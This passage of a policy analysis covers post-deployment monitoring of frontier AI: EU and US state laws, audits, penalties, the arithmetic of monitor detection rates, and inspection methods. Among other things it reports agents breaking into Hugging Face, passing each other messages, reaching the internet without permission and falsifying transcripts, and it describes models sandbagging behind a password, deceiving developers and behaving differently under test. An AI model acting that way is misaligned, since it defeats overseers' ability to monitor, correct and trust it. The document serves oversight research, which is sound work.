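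The powers to enter and search also apply only within the EU. Many frontier developers have their headquarters and most of their safety staff elsewhere, so an office in Dublin or Paris may hold few of the relevant records. The amendment also allows remote inspections, which may be more useful.

### When a company builds on someone else's model

Many high-risk systems will run on another company's model, and their providers will need that company's help to monitor them. The Act requires the two companies to agree in writing on what information and technical access the provider will get. Suppliers of free and open-source components are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose model.

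The duty is weaker if someone turns an ordinary AI system into a high-risk one. For example, if a hospital adapts a general chatbot to decide which emergency patients to see first, the hospital becomes the provider and takes on the monitoring duties. The chatbot's original provider must normally tell the hospital about the system's known limitations and possible failures, and give it access for testing. But the original provider can avoid this duty by clearly specifying that nobody should change its system into a high-risk one.

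A company has good reasons to rule out uses it never tested for, but as a result, a new provider may have a legal duty to monitor the system without a right to information it needs to do so.

### Frameworks in American state law

Illinois's law on frontier models, SB 315, largely follows those of California and New York, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Developers must publish a safety framework, issue a report on each new model, report critical safety incidents and register with state regulators. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026).

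The Illinois law is the most demanding of the three. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Most duties fall on large developers, those with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. They must have a framework from 1 January 2028.

The framework must describe how the developer approaches ten matters, including deciding which capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, reducing such risks, using outside assessors, protecting unreleased models from theft, and identifying and responding to critical safety incidents. A risk is catastrophic if the model could materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve a model that helps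 with weapons of mass destruction, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades control.

A framework of this kind contains only part of a monitoring plan. It names the harms and describes a response to incidents, but the law doesn't require it to state which data the developer will collect after release, how many cases the developer would need to notice a problem, or by when the developer will report. The law requires a developer to describe its approach to each of the ten matters but sets no standard for those approaches, so describing a poor one still meets the requirement.

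The report on a new model must summarise the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the role of outside evaluators. The developer must publish it before or at the same time as the release, so the state has no guaranteed time to read it first. The Act also gives the state no power to delay the release if it finds a problem.

From January 2027, Illinois bars large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state unless they have filed a current disclosure statement and paid a fee. The statement covers the company's names, addresses, owners and contact people. It contains nothing about safety, and the state agency that receives it doesn't approve it.

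Developers can also change their frameworks without permission, but they must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days of a material change. In the EU, a drug company that wants to make a substantial change to an imposed safety study must submit the change first. An AI developer could weaken its commitments before explaining why, though the public would be able to see what it had dropped.

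### What counts as an incident

Developers in Illinois and New York have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). In Illinois, the 72 hours start when the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has happened. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

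The short deadline applies to a narrow set of events. In Illinois, theft of a model or loss of control over one counts only if it results in death or injury, and a catastrophic risk counts only once it has caused harm. The only event that counts without harm is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, provided the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

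Illinois law doesn't seem to require a report if a model escapes its developer's control and destroys $10 million worth of a company's data, as long as the model didn't deceive the developer and nobody is hurt. Drug regulators learn a lot from suspected reactions that affect one person at a time, but Illinois will mostly hear about events that are already serious. A developer that isn't looking for deception by its model also won't have any to report.

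The state will get some earlier information about models that developers use internally. Large developers must send it a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that they set out in writing. These summaries are confidential, so outsiders won't be able to check them.

### The yearly audit in Illinois

Illinois is the only one of the three states to require independent audits (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). From 2028, or 90 days after it first qualifies as large if that is later, each large developer must hire an outside auditor every year. The law firm Cooley (2026) sees this as a move from requiring companies to document how they manage risk to requiring them to show that their processes work as intended.

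The auditor must report whether the developer has substantially complied with the law's requirements, which include following the developer's own framework. The auditor must also describe any material deviations and assess the developer's internal controls. The law doesn't require the auditor to assess whether the framework covers the right harms or whether its methods could detect them, so a developer could pass by faithfully following a weak framework.

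Under the law, the auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's payment may not depend on the result. But the developer still chooses and pays its auditor, as the factories in Gujarat did before the trial. An auditor that wants to be hired again next year has a motive to be lenient, even if this year's fee does not depend on the result.

Auditors have a right to all the materials they reasonably need, including unredacted versions of published documents. The developer can limit how auditors use these materials, for instance by making them read documents on its premises or restricting note-taking. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state. It may redact trade secrets and information that could endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national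 security, even when state officials ask to see the report.

The law gives the developer 30 days to publish the report but sets no deadline for the auditor to finish it. An auditor hired in late 2028 might not deliver a report until 2029. The first auditors will also have little to examine, because the duties to have a framework and to audit it begin on the same day.

Illinois has an audit but no inspection, as those terms are defined for drugs and devices. The Act does not give the state agency or the attorney general a right to enter a developer's offices or search its monitoring records, so no public inspector will repeat the auditor's work. The attorney general could still seek documents in a lawsuit.

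Employees may partly make up for this. Illinois law protects staff who work on critical safety risks if they report a specific and substantial danger or a violation to the authorities. Large developers must also let them report concerns anonymously inside the company, give them monthly updates and share the reports with directors every quarter. California protects whistleblowers too, but New York's law has no such provisions, according to Davis Wright Tremaine. The UK's drug inspectors can visit a company at short notice after a tip, whereas Illinois would have to sue the developer or ask it questions.

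### What a violation costs

Only the attorney general can sue for penalties under the Illinois law, and private citizens can't sue under it. New York's law also bars private suits, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. California likewise leaves civil penalties to its attorney general, but employees can sue over retaliation.

The maximum penalty in Illinois is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. It applies to a developer that breaks its own framework, misses a required report or audit, or makes materially false statements about its compliance. A $1 million penalty is 0.2% of yearly revenue for a company that barely qualifies as large and 0.0025% for one with revenue of $40 billion.

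The EU can fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €40 billion could be fined up to €1.2 billion, the amount in the previous section's deterrence example. At that example's 14% yearly chance of discovery, the expected fine is €168 million a year, compared with $140,000 for a $1 million penalty. Even if the yearly audit made discovery certain, a developer that cared only about money would risk the $1 million penalty unless compliance cost less than that, and $1 million probably wouldn't pay for a small monitoring team.

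The total could be higher if the attorney general counted several violations separately. Ten violations could cost $28 million, with $1 million for the first and $3 million for each of the other nine. The law has no rule for counting a monitoring failure that lasts for months or affects several models. Developers may worry more about a public lawsuit than about the penalties.

For the systems it supervises, the AI Office can also impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover on a company that refuses an inspection or ignores an order. For a company with a turnover of €40 billion, the maximum is about €5.5 million a day. In Illinois, the penalty for failing to file a disclosure statement is $1,000 a day.

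These fines are maximums, and the FDA's handling of missed safety studies and the EU's case against Roche suggest that authorities may seldom impose them. Illinois's small fine could deter more than the EU's large one if the state's attorney general regularly collected it.

### Voluntary checks

California is building up a supply of qualified assessors before requiring anyone to use them. SB 813, which became law on 9 September 2026, gives a state agency until 1 January 2028 to act on selecting and regulating independent verification organisations, according to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). These are bodies with demonstrated expertise in assessing AI risks. The agency must also convene working groups on standards. Each organisation must report yearly to the agency and the legislature, starting no sooner than 12 months after it is designated.

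The scheme is voluntary for developers, according to a press release from the California State Senate. An early draft would have protected developers with certified models in injury lawsuits, because courts would have presumed that they had taken reasonable care unless the plaintiff showed otherwise. The official summary of the final version mentions no such protection, so developers will need another reason to take part, such as customers who insist on certification.

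Some drafts would also have made SB 813 depend on the passage of AB 1405, a separate California bill on AI auditors. The final summary doesn't include that condition.

Other governments are considering similar bodies. Under a discussion draft in Congress, the Great American AI Act, the federal government would license auditing organisations and large developers would have to hire them, according to DLA Piper (2026). Virginia has passed a law requiring officials to study the idea. If Congress required audits, Illinois could let developers comply with the federal rules instead of its own, provided the federal rules were at least substantially equivalent.

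For now, the federal government relies on promises. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed an accord at the White House that covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press. The companies are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Trump called the accord "morally binding", NDTV Profit reported, but nobody can enforce it in court. A signatory could drop its auditor without breaking any law, unless it was a large developer in Illinois after the start of 2028.

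## What review of a frontier AI monitoring plan would involve

Even the framework that Illinois requires can omit figures for monitoring, so a reviewer may have none to assess. A review is useful only if the developer commits to figures and dates that could prove inadequate.

### What the developer has to commit to

The table uses invented examples to compare vague wording with wording a reviewer could test. A session is one conversation with the model, or one task a user gives it. A monitor is software, often another AI model, that reads sessions and flags those that look harmful. A planted session is a test in which staff pose as people misusing the model.

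| Part of the plan | Wording that nobody can fault | Wording that a reviewer can test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Harms | "We monitor for misuse" | A named harm, such as real help with breaking into a computer network, and a rule for deciding which sessions count |
| Data sources | "We draw on a range of signals" | Sessions on the developer's own service, monthly reports from its 50 largest business customers, and incident reports from outsiders |
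| Share of use covered | "We regularly review conversations" | A random 1% of sessions, with none from customers whose contracts forbid it |
| Detection performance | "Our monitors are state of the art" | The monitor caught 50 of 100 planted sessions and flags 1 in 1,000 harmless ones |
| Response time | "We act promptly" | Staff read every flag within three days and decide what to do within a week |
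| Threshold for restricting the model | "We take appropriate action" | After two confirmed cases in 30 days, the developer switches off the feature involved |
| Changes that reopen the review | "We update the plan as needed" | A new model, a new tool for the model, or fewer than 40 catches in 100 planted sessions |

The list of harms is the hardest part to review, because a reviewer has to notice what is missing. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) report that methods for anticipating misuse are still immature and that most organisations don't systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems. They also point to a growing number of published catalogues of AI harms. A reviewer could compare the plan with one of these catalogues and ask the developer to justify each omission, as European drug companies have to discuss the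 risks they leave off their lists of important concerns.

The data sources matter because each misses different information. Suppose someone uses a model to write letters that trick pensioners out of their savings. The session may look like ordinary help with a polite letter in the developer's records. A company with an email product built on the model might notice that one customer sent the letter to 40,000 people, and a bank would hear from the victims. The developer therefore needs data from its own model, other companies' applications and incidents in the outside world, and a way to connect them. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023), a discussion paper based on a literature review and interviews with 20 experts, recommends that companies and professionals who use a model also report incidents, including near misses. It adds that regulators need to indicate clearly what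 to report, or developers can claim ignorance.

Contracts with business customers can also limit how much use the developer can monitor. If these contracts forbid the developer to read a fifth of all sessions, it can monitor at most 80%, and people who want to avoid monitoring have a reason to use those customers' services. A plan that reports only average coverage would not show this gap.

### One harm in a million sessions

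A reviewer can test much of such a plan with arithmetic. Suppose the harm occurs in one of every million sessions. The developer checks a random 1% of sessions, the monitor detects half of the harmful sessions it reads, and it wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 harmless ones. The chance that any given session leads to a real detection is

1/1,000,000 × 1/100 × 1/2 = 1 in 200 million

By the rule of three, a 95% chance of at least one detection takes about 600 million sessions, three times as many as it takes to get one detection on average. The developer checks 6 million of them, and the monitor raises about 6,000 false alarms and flags three real cases on average, so only about one alarm in 2,000 is real. The calculation assumes that the people who read the alarms recognise the real cases.

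If the model handles 10 million sessions a day, 600 million sessions take 60 days. About 600 harmful sessions occur in that time, and the monitor misses nearly all of them.

The developer detects 1% × 50% = 0.5% of harmful sessions. If it reports after three months that it has found no cases, the rule of three implies that up to 3/0.005 = 600 may have occurred. That figure is the same whether the model handled 60 million sessions or 6 billion, so it doesn't depend on how rare the harm is. A reviewer should ask for it before release, because after release people will find a report of "no known incidents" much more reassuring.

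Reviewers can use the same calculation to check whether a promised date is realistic. Suppose the developer claims a 95% chance of finding the problem within 30 days. There will be 300 million sessions in that time, so the chance of at least one detection is 1 − e^(−1.5), or about 78%. The developer could reach 95% by checking 2% of sessions instead of 1%.

### What a reviewer could ask the developer to change

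Checking every session would cut the wait for the first detection from 60 days to about 14 hours. The monitor would still have to read about 6 million sessions before then, so it would raise the same 6,000 false alarms, but within 14 hours. It would then continue to raise 10,000 a day. If each takes ten minutes to read, the developer needs more than 200 people working eight-hour days, compared with about two at 1% coverage.

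A second, slower monitor could solve most of this. If it rereads everything the first one flags, dismisses 99% of the false alarms and keeps 90% of the true ones, the staff are back to about 100 false alarms a day, and the two monitors together catch 45% of harmful sessions. The developer then has a 95% chance of a detection within about 16 hours. This takes more computing rather than more staff, and a reviewer can reasonably ask why the developer chose not to add a second monitor.

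The developer could instead check the sessions most likely to be harmful. If 2% of sessions involve computer security, and 80% of the harmful sessions are among them, the developer can check half of that group with as many checks as a 1% sample of all sessions would take. It then detects 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 20% of harmful sessions instead of 0.5%, and needs 15 million sessions instead of 600 million. These figures depend on the 80% estimate, which the developer can make only by also checking some sessions on other subjects, so a reviewer should insist on keeping a random sample.

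The estimated detection rate needs the most scrutiny. If the monitor caught 10 of 20 planted sessions, the 95% confidence interval for its true rate runs from about 27% to 73%. At 27%, the original plan would need about 110 days instead of 60. A larger test narrows the interval, but the estimate can still be wrong if the staff who wrote the planted sessions think alike or don't think like criminals.

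A monitor that detects half the cases might have an even chance of catching any harmful session, in which case somebody who keeps misusing the model will probably get caught eventually. Or it might catch every attempt in English and none in Tamil. Both monitors would score 50% on a test with equal numbers of English and Tamil attempts, but the second would never catch the Tamil ones. A reviewer should therefore ask for the results by language, subject and method of attack.

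Harmful sessions also continue between an alarm and the response to it. The first real detection comes after 20 days on average, by which time about 200 harmful sessions have taken place. If staff take three days to read the flag and five more to decide and act, another 80 take place. Each confirmed case represents about 200 harmful sessions, so under a rule that restricts the model after two confirmed cases, an average of 400 take place before the delay starts. The threshold is therefore less strict than it may look.

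Whether 400 is acceptable depends on the harm. It may be acceptable for rude or misleading answers, because the developer can learn from the sample and improve the model. If a single session could help someone make a biological weapon, no sampling plan is good enough, and the developer has to stop the answer before the user sees it. In that case, the reviewer should ignore the waiting time and look at the share of harmful answers that get through, which is half with this monitor even if it checks every session.

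### When the model changes

*Certified Safe* (2024) describes how an imaginary American agency could approve frontier models, based mainly on how the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies aircraft. The process would also cover changes developers make after release. A developer would tell the agency when it planned to fine-tune a model (train it further on a narrower set of examples) to fix a safety problem. The model would normally stay in use, but if the change was significant, some of the original tests would be run again.

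That is sensible for urgent repairs, since making developers wait for permission would leave known faults in place. But it also means the change reaches users before anyone outside the company has looked at it. The Ada Lovelace Institute suggests that developers could document foreseeable changes in advance, as makers of AI-enabled medical devices do in their change plans. It warns that companies in other industries, including aviation, have under-reported changes to avoid costs such as retraining.

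A developer and a regulator could agree more easily on a test of the monitor than on whether a change is significant. Suppose an update to the model reduces the monitor's detection rate from 50% to 20%. The original plan would then need 1.5 billion sessions, or 150 days, for a 95% chance of a detection. Confirmed cases would also fall by 60%, just as they might if the model had become safer. Only a new set of planted sessions would distinguish the two explanations. A hundred sessions would easily reveal a fall that large, but an 80% chance of noticing a fall from 50% to 45% would require about 600.

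One reason to expect a monitor to weaken is that its makers trained and tested it on what earlier models did, and a more capable model may cause the same harm in a way they haven't seen. Carpenter and Ezell (2024) point out in *An FDA for AI?* that training can also teach a model to behave well in tests but differently in use. *Certified Safe* describes research in which a model imitated a less capable one unless the user supplied a password. A monitor that passed its test on such a model would have been checked only against the weaker version.

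OpenAI said in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach the level of cyber capability defined as critical in its safety framework. If a developer has measured its monitor's detection rate only on a model below that level, a reviewer has little reason to accept the figure for a model that has reached it. OpenAI's statement is not evidence that any monitor had become worse, however.

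A model can become more dangerous even if nobody alters it, because outsiders may find better ways to prompt it or build software that lets it carry out longer tasks. *Certified Safe* therefore recommends repeating the capability tests periodically with the best techniques available at the time. A plan should include a date for repeating the tests as well as a list of changes, because a new technique from a university won't appear in the developer's record of updates.

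### How far the comparison with drugs holds

A drug company applies to sell a drug for a particular disease, and its monitoring plan starts from the patients who have that disease. A frontier model has no single intended use. The same model may help with tax returns and with attacks on software, so the list of possible harms has no natural end. Carpenter and Ezell note that the things that could go wrong with a drug are also infinite in theory, but in practice regulators know where to look for most of them. Many drugs strain the liver, for example, and there are established ways to measure the damage.

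AI has few outcome measures of that kind. Doctors reading the same blood test will usually agree on whether a patient's liver is failing, but people reading the same session may disagree about whether the model gave real help with an attack or repeated information found in any textbook. A plan can partly deal with this by having two people grade a sample independently and reporting how often they agree. If they agree on only 60% of the flagged sessions, whether the threshold of two confirmed cases is met depends mostly on who read them.

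Some harms have no past record. Carpenter and Ezell compare testing AI models by trying to provoke bad behaviour with the stress tests that financial regulators run on banks. Both are biased towards scenarios that people have already imagined. The stress tests that regulators ran before the 2008 financial crisis did not include a severe enough fall in house prices.

Frequent updates are a problem mainly because review is slow. EU drug regulators may take 60 days over an imposed safety study. If an AI regulator took that long over each change and a developer updated its model every month, each response would arrive after the next version was in use. *Certified Safe* assumed a new generation of models every one to two years, which gave its imaginary agency time for several rounds of negotiation. Developers have since become faster. For review to be workable, the regulator would have to approve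 the monitoring system once and then look only at what had changed.

Monitoring an AI model is easier than monitoring a drug in one respect, though. Drug companies rarely see the patients who take their products, and a safety study may need years to recruit a thousand of them. A developer that runs a model on its own computers can record every session and may collect 600 million in two months. It can also change the model or switch it off for everyone within hours. These are good reasons to demand more precise promises from AI developers than from drug companies. But the records cover only what happens during a session, so a developer can see that someone asked for attack software but not whether the attack took place.

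This advantage disappears if the developer releases the model's weights, the numbers learned in training and needed to run it. People can then run the model on their own computers, where the developer sees none of the sessions and so can't detect anything, however many there are.

A recall isn't possible either. When the liquid medicine Elixir Sulfanilamide began killing people in the United States in 1937, the FDA sent out nearly all of its inspectors and chemists to retrieve it. According to *Certified Safe*, more than 100 people had died by the time the FDA had collected the remaining 234 gallons, but collecting them ended the danger. The Ada Lovelace Institute wants websites that host models to have a duty to restrict or remove harmful models, which would slow the spread of new copies but wouldn't affect the copies people already have.

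A monitoring plan for an open-weight model would have to rely on incident reports and on data from companies that run the model for others. Since users can fine-tune the model to remove its safeguards, the developer should test it in that state before release. The reviewer's most useful question may be whether the developer has first offered the model through its own service for long enough to learn how people misuse it. Nobody can withdraw the model after its weights are public, so the developer could not act on a threshold for withdrawal.

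Theft can also cause harm before release. Carpenter and Ezell point out that an abandoned drug sits on a shelf, with little risk that anyone will seize and use it. But a stolen model works as well as the original, even if the developer had decided not to release it. A monitoring plan that begins on the day of release is therefore too late for this harm.

### Arguments over approval before release

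The case for requiring approval rests largely on the regulator's leverage over a company that can't yet sell its product. The AI Now Institute, an American research organisation, calls approval before sale potentially the most powerful stage of regulation. Its *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) adds that the FDA's power to act falls significantly once a drug is on the market. The poor record of safety studies done after approval in the United States supports this.

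The AI Now Institute doesn't endorse a new agency, and it doubts that the FDA's approach suits general-purpose models. It thinks this approach works best for finished applications, where a regulator can ask whether the product is safe and effective for a particular job. It may be impossible to identify every possible harm from the underlying models in advance. The institute suggests looking instead at how financial regulators deal with risks to the whole financial system.

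The Ada Lovelace Institute proposes two approvals, with the burden of proof on the developer. A developer would need the first before making a model widely available, because that is the most obvious point at which risks can spread beyond anyone's control. A company that wanted to use the model in a critical setting, such as an energy system, would need a second approval from that industry's regulator.

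Review would be difficult because there is no agreement on what a developer should have to prove. The Ada Lovelace Institute proposes starting with transparency requirements and exploratory evidence, then tightening the rules as standards develop. Under this approach, a regulator might approve almost any model with thorough paperwork in the early years. Because that would be a weak check on the model, the regulator would have good reason to be strict about the monitoring plan, which it would rely on to correct mistaken approvals.

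*Certified Safe* would also require permission before training. A developer planning to use more than 10²⁶ computing operations would have to predict the model's abilities at several points during training and show that its safety and security measures were adequate. If the finished model passed its tests, the agency would issue a document that lists the permitted uses and could include monitoring requirements and emergency shutdown procedures.

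The proposal grades 12 obstacles it faces and classes five of them as deep, meaning that approval can't work without much more research. These include listing the requirements that would make a model safe to release, testing whether a model meets them, and stopping a company from secretly using an unapproved model or swapping it for the approved one. For commercial space launches, the FAA can require that the expected number of casualties from the listed hazards not exceed 0.0001, but no one can calculate such a figure for a frontier model.

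Carpenter and Ezell start from the conditions that make approval work for drugs. The regulator can identify the product and the company, knows how to measure the main risks, and can see whether the company has run its tests. Drugs are also hard to develop and sell in secret, partly because insurers and doctors deal only with recognised products. Frontier AI meets these conditions poorly. When someone fine-tunes a model or connects it to new software, it is unclear whether the result is a new product. Companies that build on a model may change its risks without knowing how to test it. A developer may also move to a country with weaker rules.

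They consider enforcement and the lack of established indicators of catastrophic risk the two greatest obstacles, but they don't conclude that approval is impossible. The largest training runs need so much computing power that its suppliers could detect them, and if only a few developers can afford such runs, a regulator can keep track of those developers.

The lack of indicators is a stronger objection to approving models than to approving monitoring plans. A regulator approving a model has to judge how likely it is to cause a disaster, whereas a reviewer can reject the plan in the example just by multiplying 1% by 50%. The reviewer doesn't have to know how often the harm occurs, because up to 600 cases could go unnoticed whatever the rate. But the objection still applies to the list of harms. If neither the developer nor the reviewer has thought of a harm, both will approve a plan that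 doesn't cover it.

Carpenter and Ezell's account of the drug industry also gives a reason to link one approval to the next. Drug companies make more money from new products than from old ones, so even a profitable company wants to stay on good terms with the regulator that will judge its next drug. *Certified Safe* argues that the same is true of frontier developers, whose models soon go out of date. A regulator could therefore refuse to consider a new model until the developer had done the monitoring it promised for the last one.

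Drug companies already have this incentive, yet they finish many of their required safety studies late or not at all. The FDA generally judges a new drug on its own evidence, even if the company hasn't finished the studies required for its older drugs. The incentive would be stronger if the regulator explicitly tied approval of a new model to the developer's unmet obligations on older ones, but the public would then sometimes wait for a useful model because of paperwork on an obsolete one.

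Another view is that governments should begin with lighter rules and learn from them, as happened with American drug law. A 1906 law let the government inspect drugs and remove them from the market, but the government could not require approval of new drugs until the 1930s. Carpenter and Ezell think governments could learn similar lessons from reporting rules for AI. They also say the most severe harms may create conditions that are hard to escape, which is the main objection to waiting. In the American case, Congress passed the approval requirement only because people had died from Elixir Sulfanilamide.

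Either approach needs qualified staff. American agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in 2022, according to Carpenter and Ezell, and the Ada Lovelace Institute says Britain's nuclear regulator has about 700 staff. A regulator for a handful of frontier developers could be much smaller, but it would compete with those developers for staff. The Ada Lovelace Institute also expects high compliance costs to favour large companies, and suggests lighter requirements for small ones with fewer users. The number of users is a reasonable guide to harms that grow with use, but not to the risk from a model that one person could use to do great damage.

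### Safety cases and risk reports

A developer could present its plan as a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe, with evidence for each step. Companies already write safety cases for aircraft, submarines and railways, and *Certified Safe* proposes them for requirements that no single test can verify. For a monitoring plan, the main claim might be that the developer will stop a certain kind of attack before it succeeds. Separate claims would cover the share of sessions monitored, the monitor's detection rate and how quickly staff respond. A reviewer could then reject one claim without having to judge the whole plan.

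*Certified Safe* draws on a 2024 paper on safety cases by Clymer and colleagues, who suggest giving each claim a probability and combining them. This can produce far too reassuring a figure. Suppose two monitors each miss 10% of harmful sessions. If their mistakes are unrelated, only 1% will get past both. But if the developer built both from the same model, they may overlook the same sessions, and as many as 10% could get past both. The reviewer should ask the developer to count how many planted sessions got past both monitors.

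Developers also publish reports on the risks of their new models, as some American states now require, and Anthropic rewrote its safety policy around such reports in February 2026. A reviewer could use a report to check that the plan includes a monitor for every harm the developer considered serious. If the developer found that its model could help with cyberattacks but planned to check sessions only for fraud, the reviewer could easily spot the omission. A report is less useful for finding harms the developer never considered, and it usually describes the model before people have used it at scale.

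There is less research on monitoring than on testing. Ziosi and colleagues surveyed the unsolved problems in managing frontier AI risks, from planning to mitigation, but left out monitoring and review to keep the work manageable. A regulator that wanted to set minimum detection rates today would have few published results to base them on.

### Starting with a small release

Because evidence is scarce, reviewers could first approve a plan for a limited release and see whether its figures hold. The Ada Lovelace Institute compares this to a clinical trial, in which a small number of people try a product while its risks are still unclear.

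In the example, suppose the developer allows only 100,000 sessions a day instead of 10 million and checks all of them instead of 1%. The monitor still reads 100,000 sessions a day, so it raises the same 100 or so false alarms, and the same two people can read them. The developer still needs 60 days for a 95% chance of a detection, but about six harmful sessions take place in that time instead of 600.

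By the end of the 60 days, the reviewer would also know how many false alarms the monitor raised and how long the staff took to read them. The detection rate would remain uncertain, because three real cases are too few to measure it. The result also depends on who gets access. If the developer admits only researchers it has vetted, few of them will try to misuse the model, and two months with few incidents will be weak evidence of what happens when everyone else can use it.

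## What inspection of a deployed frontier AI model could check

Once a model is in wide use, an inspector can check whether the figures in the developer's monitoring plan hold. The inspector could borrow some methods from drug inspectors and others from the private evaluators who worked inside Anthropic and OpenAI in 2026. An inspection would have four steps, each needing different access.

| Step | Access the inspector needs | Main obstacle |
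| --- | --- | --- |
| Compare the plan with the records | Daily counts of sessions and alarms, response times, staff rotas and past decisions | The developer keeps the records, and some contain users' private conversations |
| Test the monitor with known cases | A way to send sessions to the monitor and to the staff who read its alarms | Few people can write realistic cases |
| Interview staff | Private conversations with people the inspector chooses | Employees may fear for their jobs |
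| Follow one incident from first alert to report | Alarms, messages, decisions and transcripts from every team involved | Trade secrets and the volume of material |

### Checking the plan against the records

Under the plan in the earlier example, the monitor checks a random 1% of 10 million daily sessions and wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 of those it checks. Staff read every flag within three days. The inspector should therefore find about 100,000 monitored sessions and 100 flags a day. If there are only 40 flags a day, the monitor may have become more accurate, or the developer may be sending it fewer sessions. The inspector could tell which by checking the daily count of monitored sessions.

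Staff rotas are just as useful to inspect. If 100 alarms arrive each day and each takes ten minutes to read, two people can roughly keep up. If one of them leaves, the other can read only 48 in an eight-hour day, so the backlog grows by 52 a day. By the end of the third day, a new alarm will wait longer than the three days the developer promised.

An inspector can check response times and past decisions without reading anyone's conversations. To check response times directly, the inspector could draw 60 closed alarms at random. If staff read all 60 on time, the rule of three gives 95% confidence that no more than 5% of all closed alarms were read late. For past decisions, the inspector could find every pair of confirmed cases within 30 days of each other and check that the developer switched off the feature, as its plan required. The inspector should also review cases that staff downgraded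 from "confirmed" to "unclear" soon after an earlier confirmed case.

Judging whether staff were right to dismiss an alarm requires reading the conversation itself, which users expect to be private. *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop, 2024) suggests asking users to donate their data or analysing it in anonymised form. With only 60 alarms, the developer's staff could remove names by hand, though the inspector may need a name to recognise a fraud. The paper also points out that different companies hold different data. If a cloud company runs the model for other businesses, the inspector may have to go to that company too.

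Unlike drugs, AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks on their own, can edit the records that inspectors check. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that agents had falsified parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, always on a small scale. An inspector therefore needs a second record that the agents can't change, such as a separate log of network connections, to compare with the transcripts.

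### Testing the monitor with known cases

The inspector can also measure the monitor's detection rate with planted sessions that the developer hasn't seen. Sending them through the ordinary service would test the whole system, but if the monitor reads only 1% of sessions, it will skip nearly all the planted ones. It is more practical to send 100 straight to the monitor and add another 20 to the queue of alarms that staff read. A senior manager has to know which sessions are planted, so that nobody reports them to the police or counts them towards the threshold for switching off a feature.

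Suppose the developer reported that the monitor caught 50 of 100 test sessions, but it catches only 30 of the inspector's 100. If the true catch rate were the same in both tests, a gap at least that large would arise by chance about once in 250 tries. If the monitor caught 40 of the inspector's sessions, the smaller gap would arise by chance about once in six tries, so the inspector would need a larger test before making an accusation. A real gap could mean that the monitor has become worse or that the inspector's sessions are harder. Rerunning the developer's original sessions would help show which.

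The rate still applies only to the kinds of cases in the test. Alex Mallen, a researcher at Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how humans could lose control of AI, made a similar point in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). He said it was very difficult to make sure that evaluation results are informative outside the test settings.

Outside researchers have tried something close to this step at both Anthropic and OpenAI. A METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its own agents and found several new weaknesses, according to METR's publications list, *Updates*. From 21 July to 11 August 2026, METR and Redwood each sent one researcher to OpenAI for a similar test, with access to internal code, documents and some technical staff. These researchers also found new weaknesses, according to Reuters' *External evaluators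 find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI told them it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

These tests show that one or two skilled people can find faults in a few weeks that the developer had missed. They tested monitors for the companies' own agents, so they didn't measure how well either company detects misuse by customers. A public inspector would also need to return and repeat the attacks, because otherwise the only evidence of a fix would be the developer's own claim.

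### What staff can explain

An inspector may see in a log that an employee closed 30 alarms in ten minutes, but has to ask why. The employee might have recognised 30 copies of one harmless session, or might have been told to clear the backlog quickly.

In its October 2025 review of an Anthropic risk report, METR used existing internal documents, written answers to its questions and interviews with key employees. Key employees can explain how the monitoring was designed, but an inspector also needs to interview the people who were on call at night.

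Employees interviewed during an inspection may not speak freely. In October 2026 OpenAI fired three employees for what it called breaches of its rules on handling sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes this. Balesni also says that former colleagues are now afraid to speak to third parties, which would make interviews with them less informative.

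Secrecy measures could also discourage staff from speaking openly to evaluators. Developers and evaluators have discussed having a company employee watch the evaluators as they work, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. That might stop leaks of research secrets, but few people will criticise their manager in front of a colleague. METR proposed in October that developers allow private interviews.

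### From the first alert to the report at OpenAI

The Hugging Face intrusion shows what an inspector could learn by following one incident. OpenAI's *OpenAI – Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) gives the dates.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | What an inspector would ask |
| --- | --- | --- |
| About 26 May | An internal team saw agents leaving each other messages and reaching the internet when they weren't allowed to | Whom did the team tell? |
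| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to a cybersecurity test, and on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it | What rule did they apply, and who could overrule them? |
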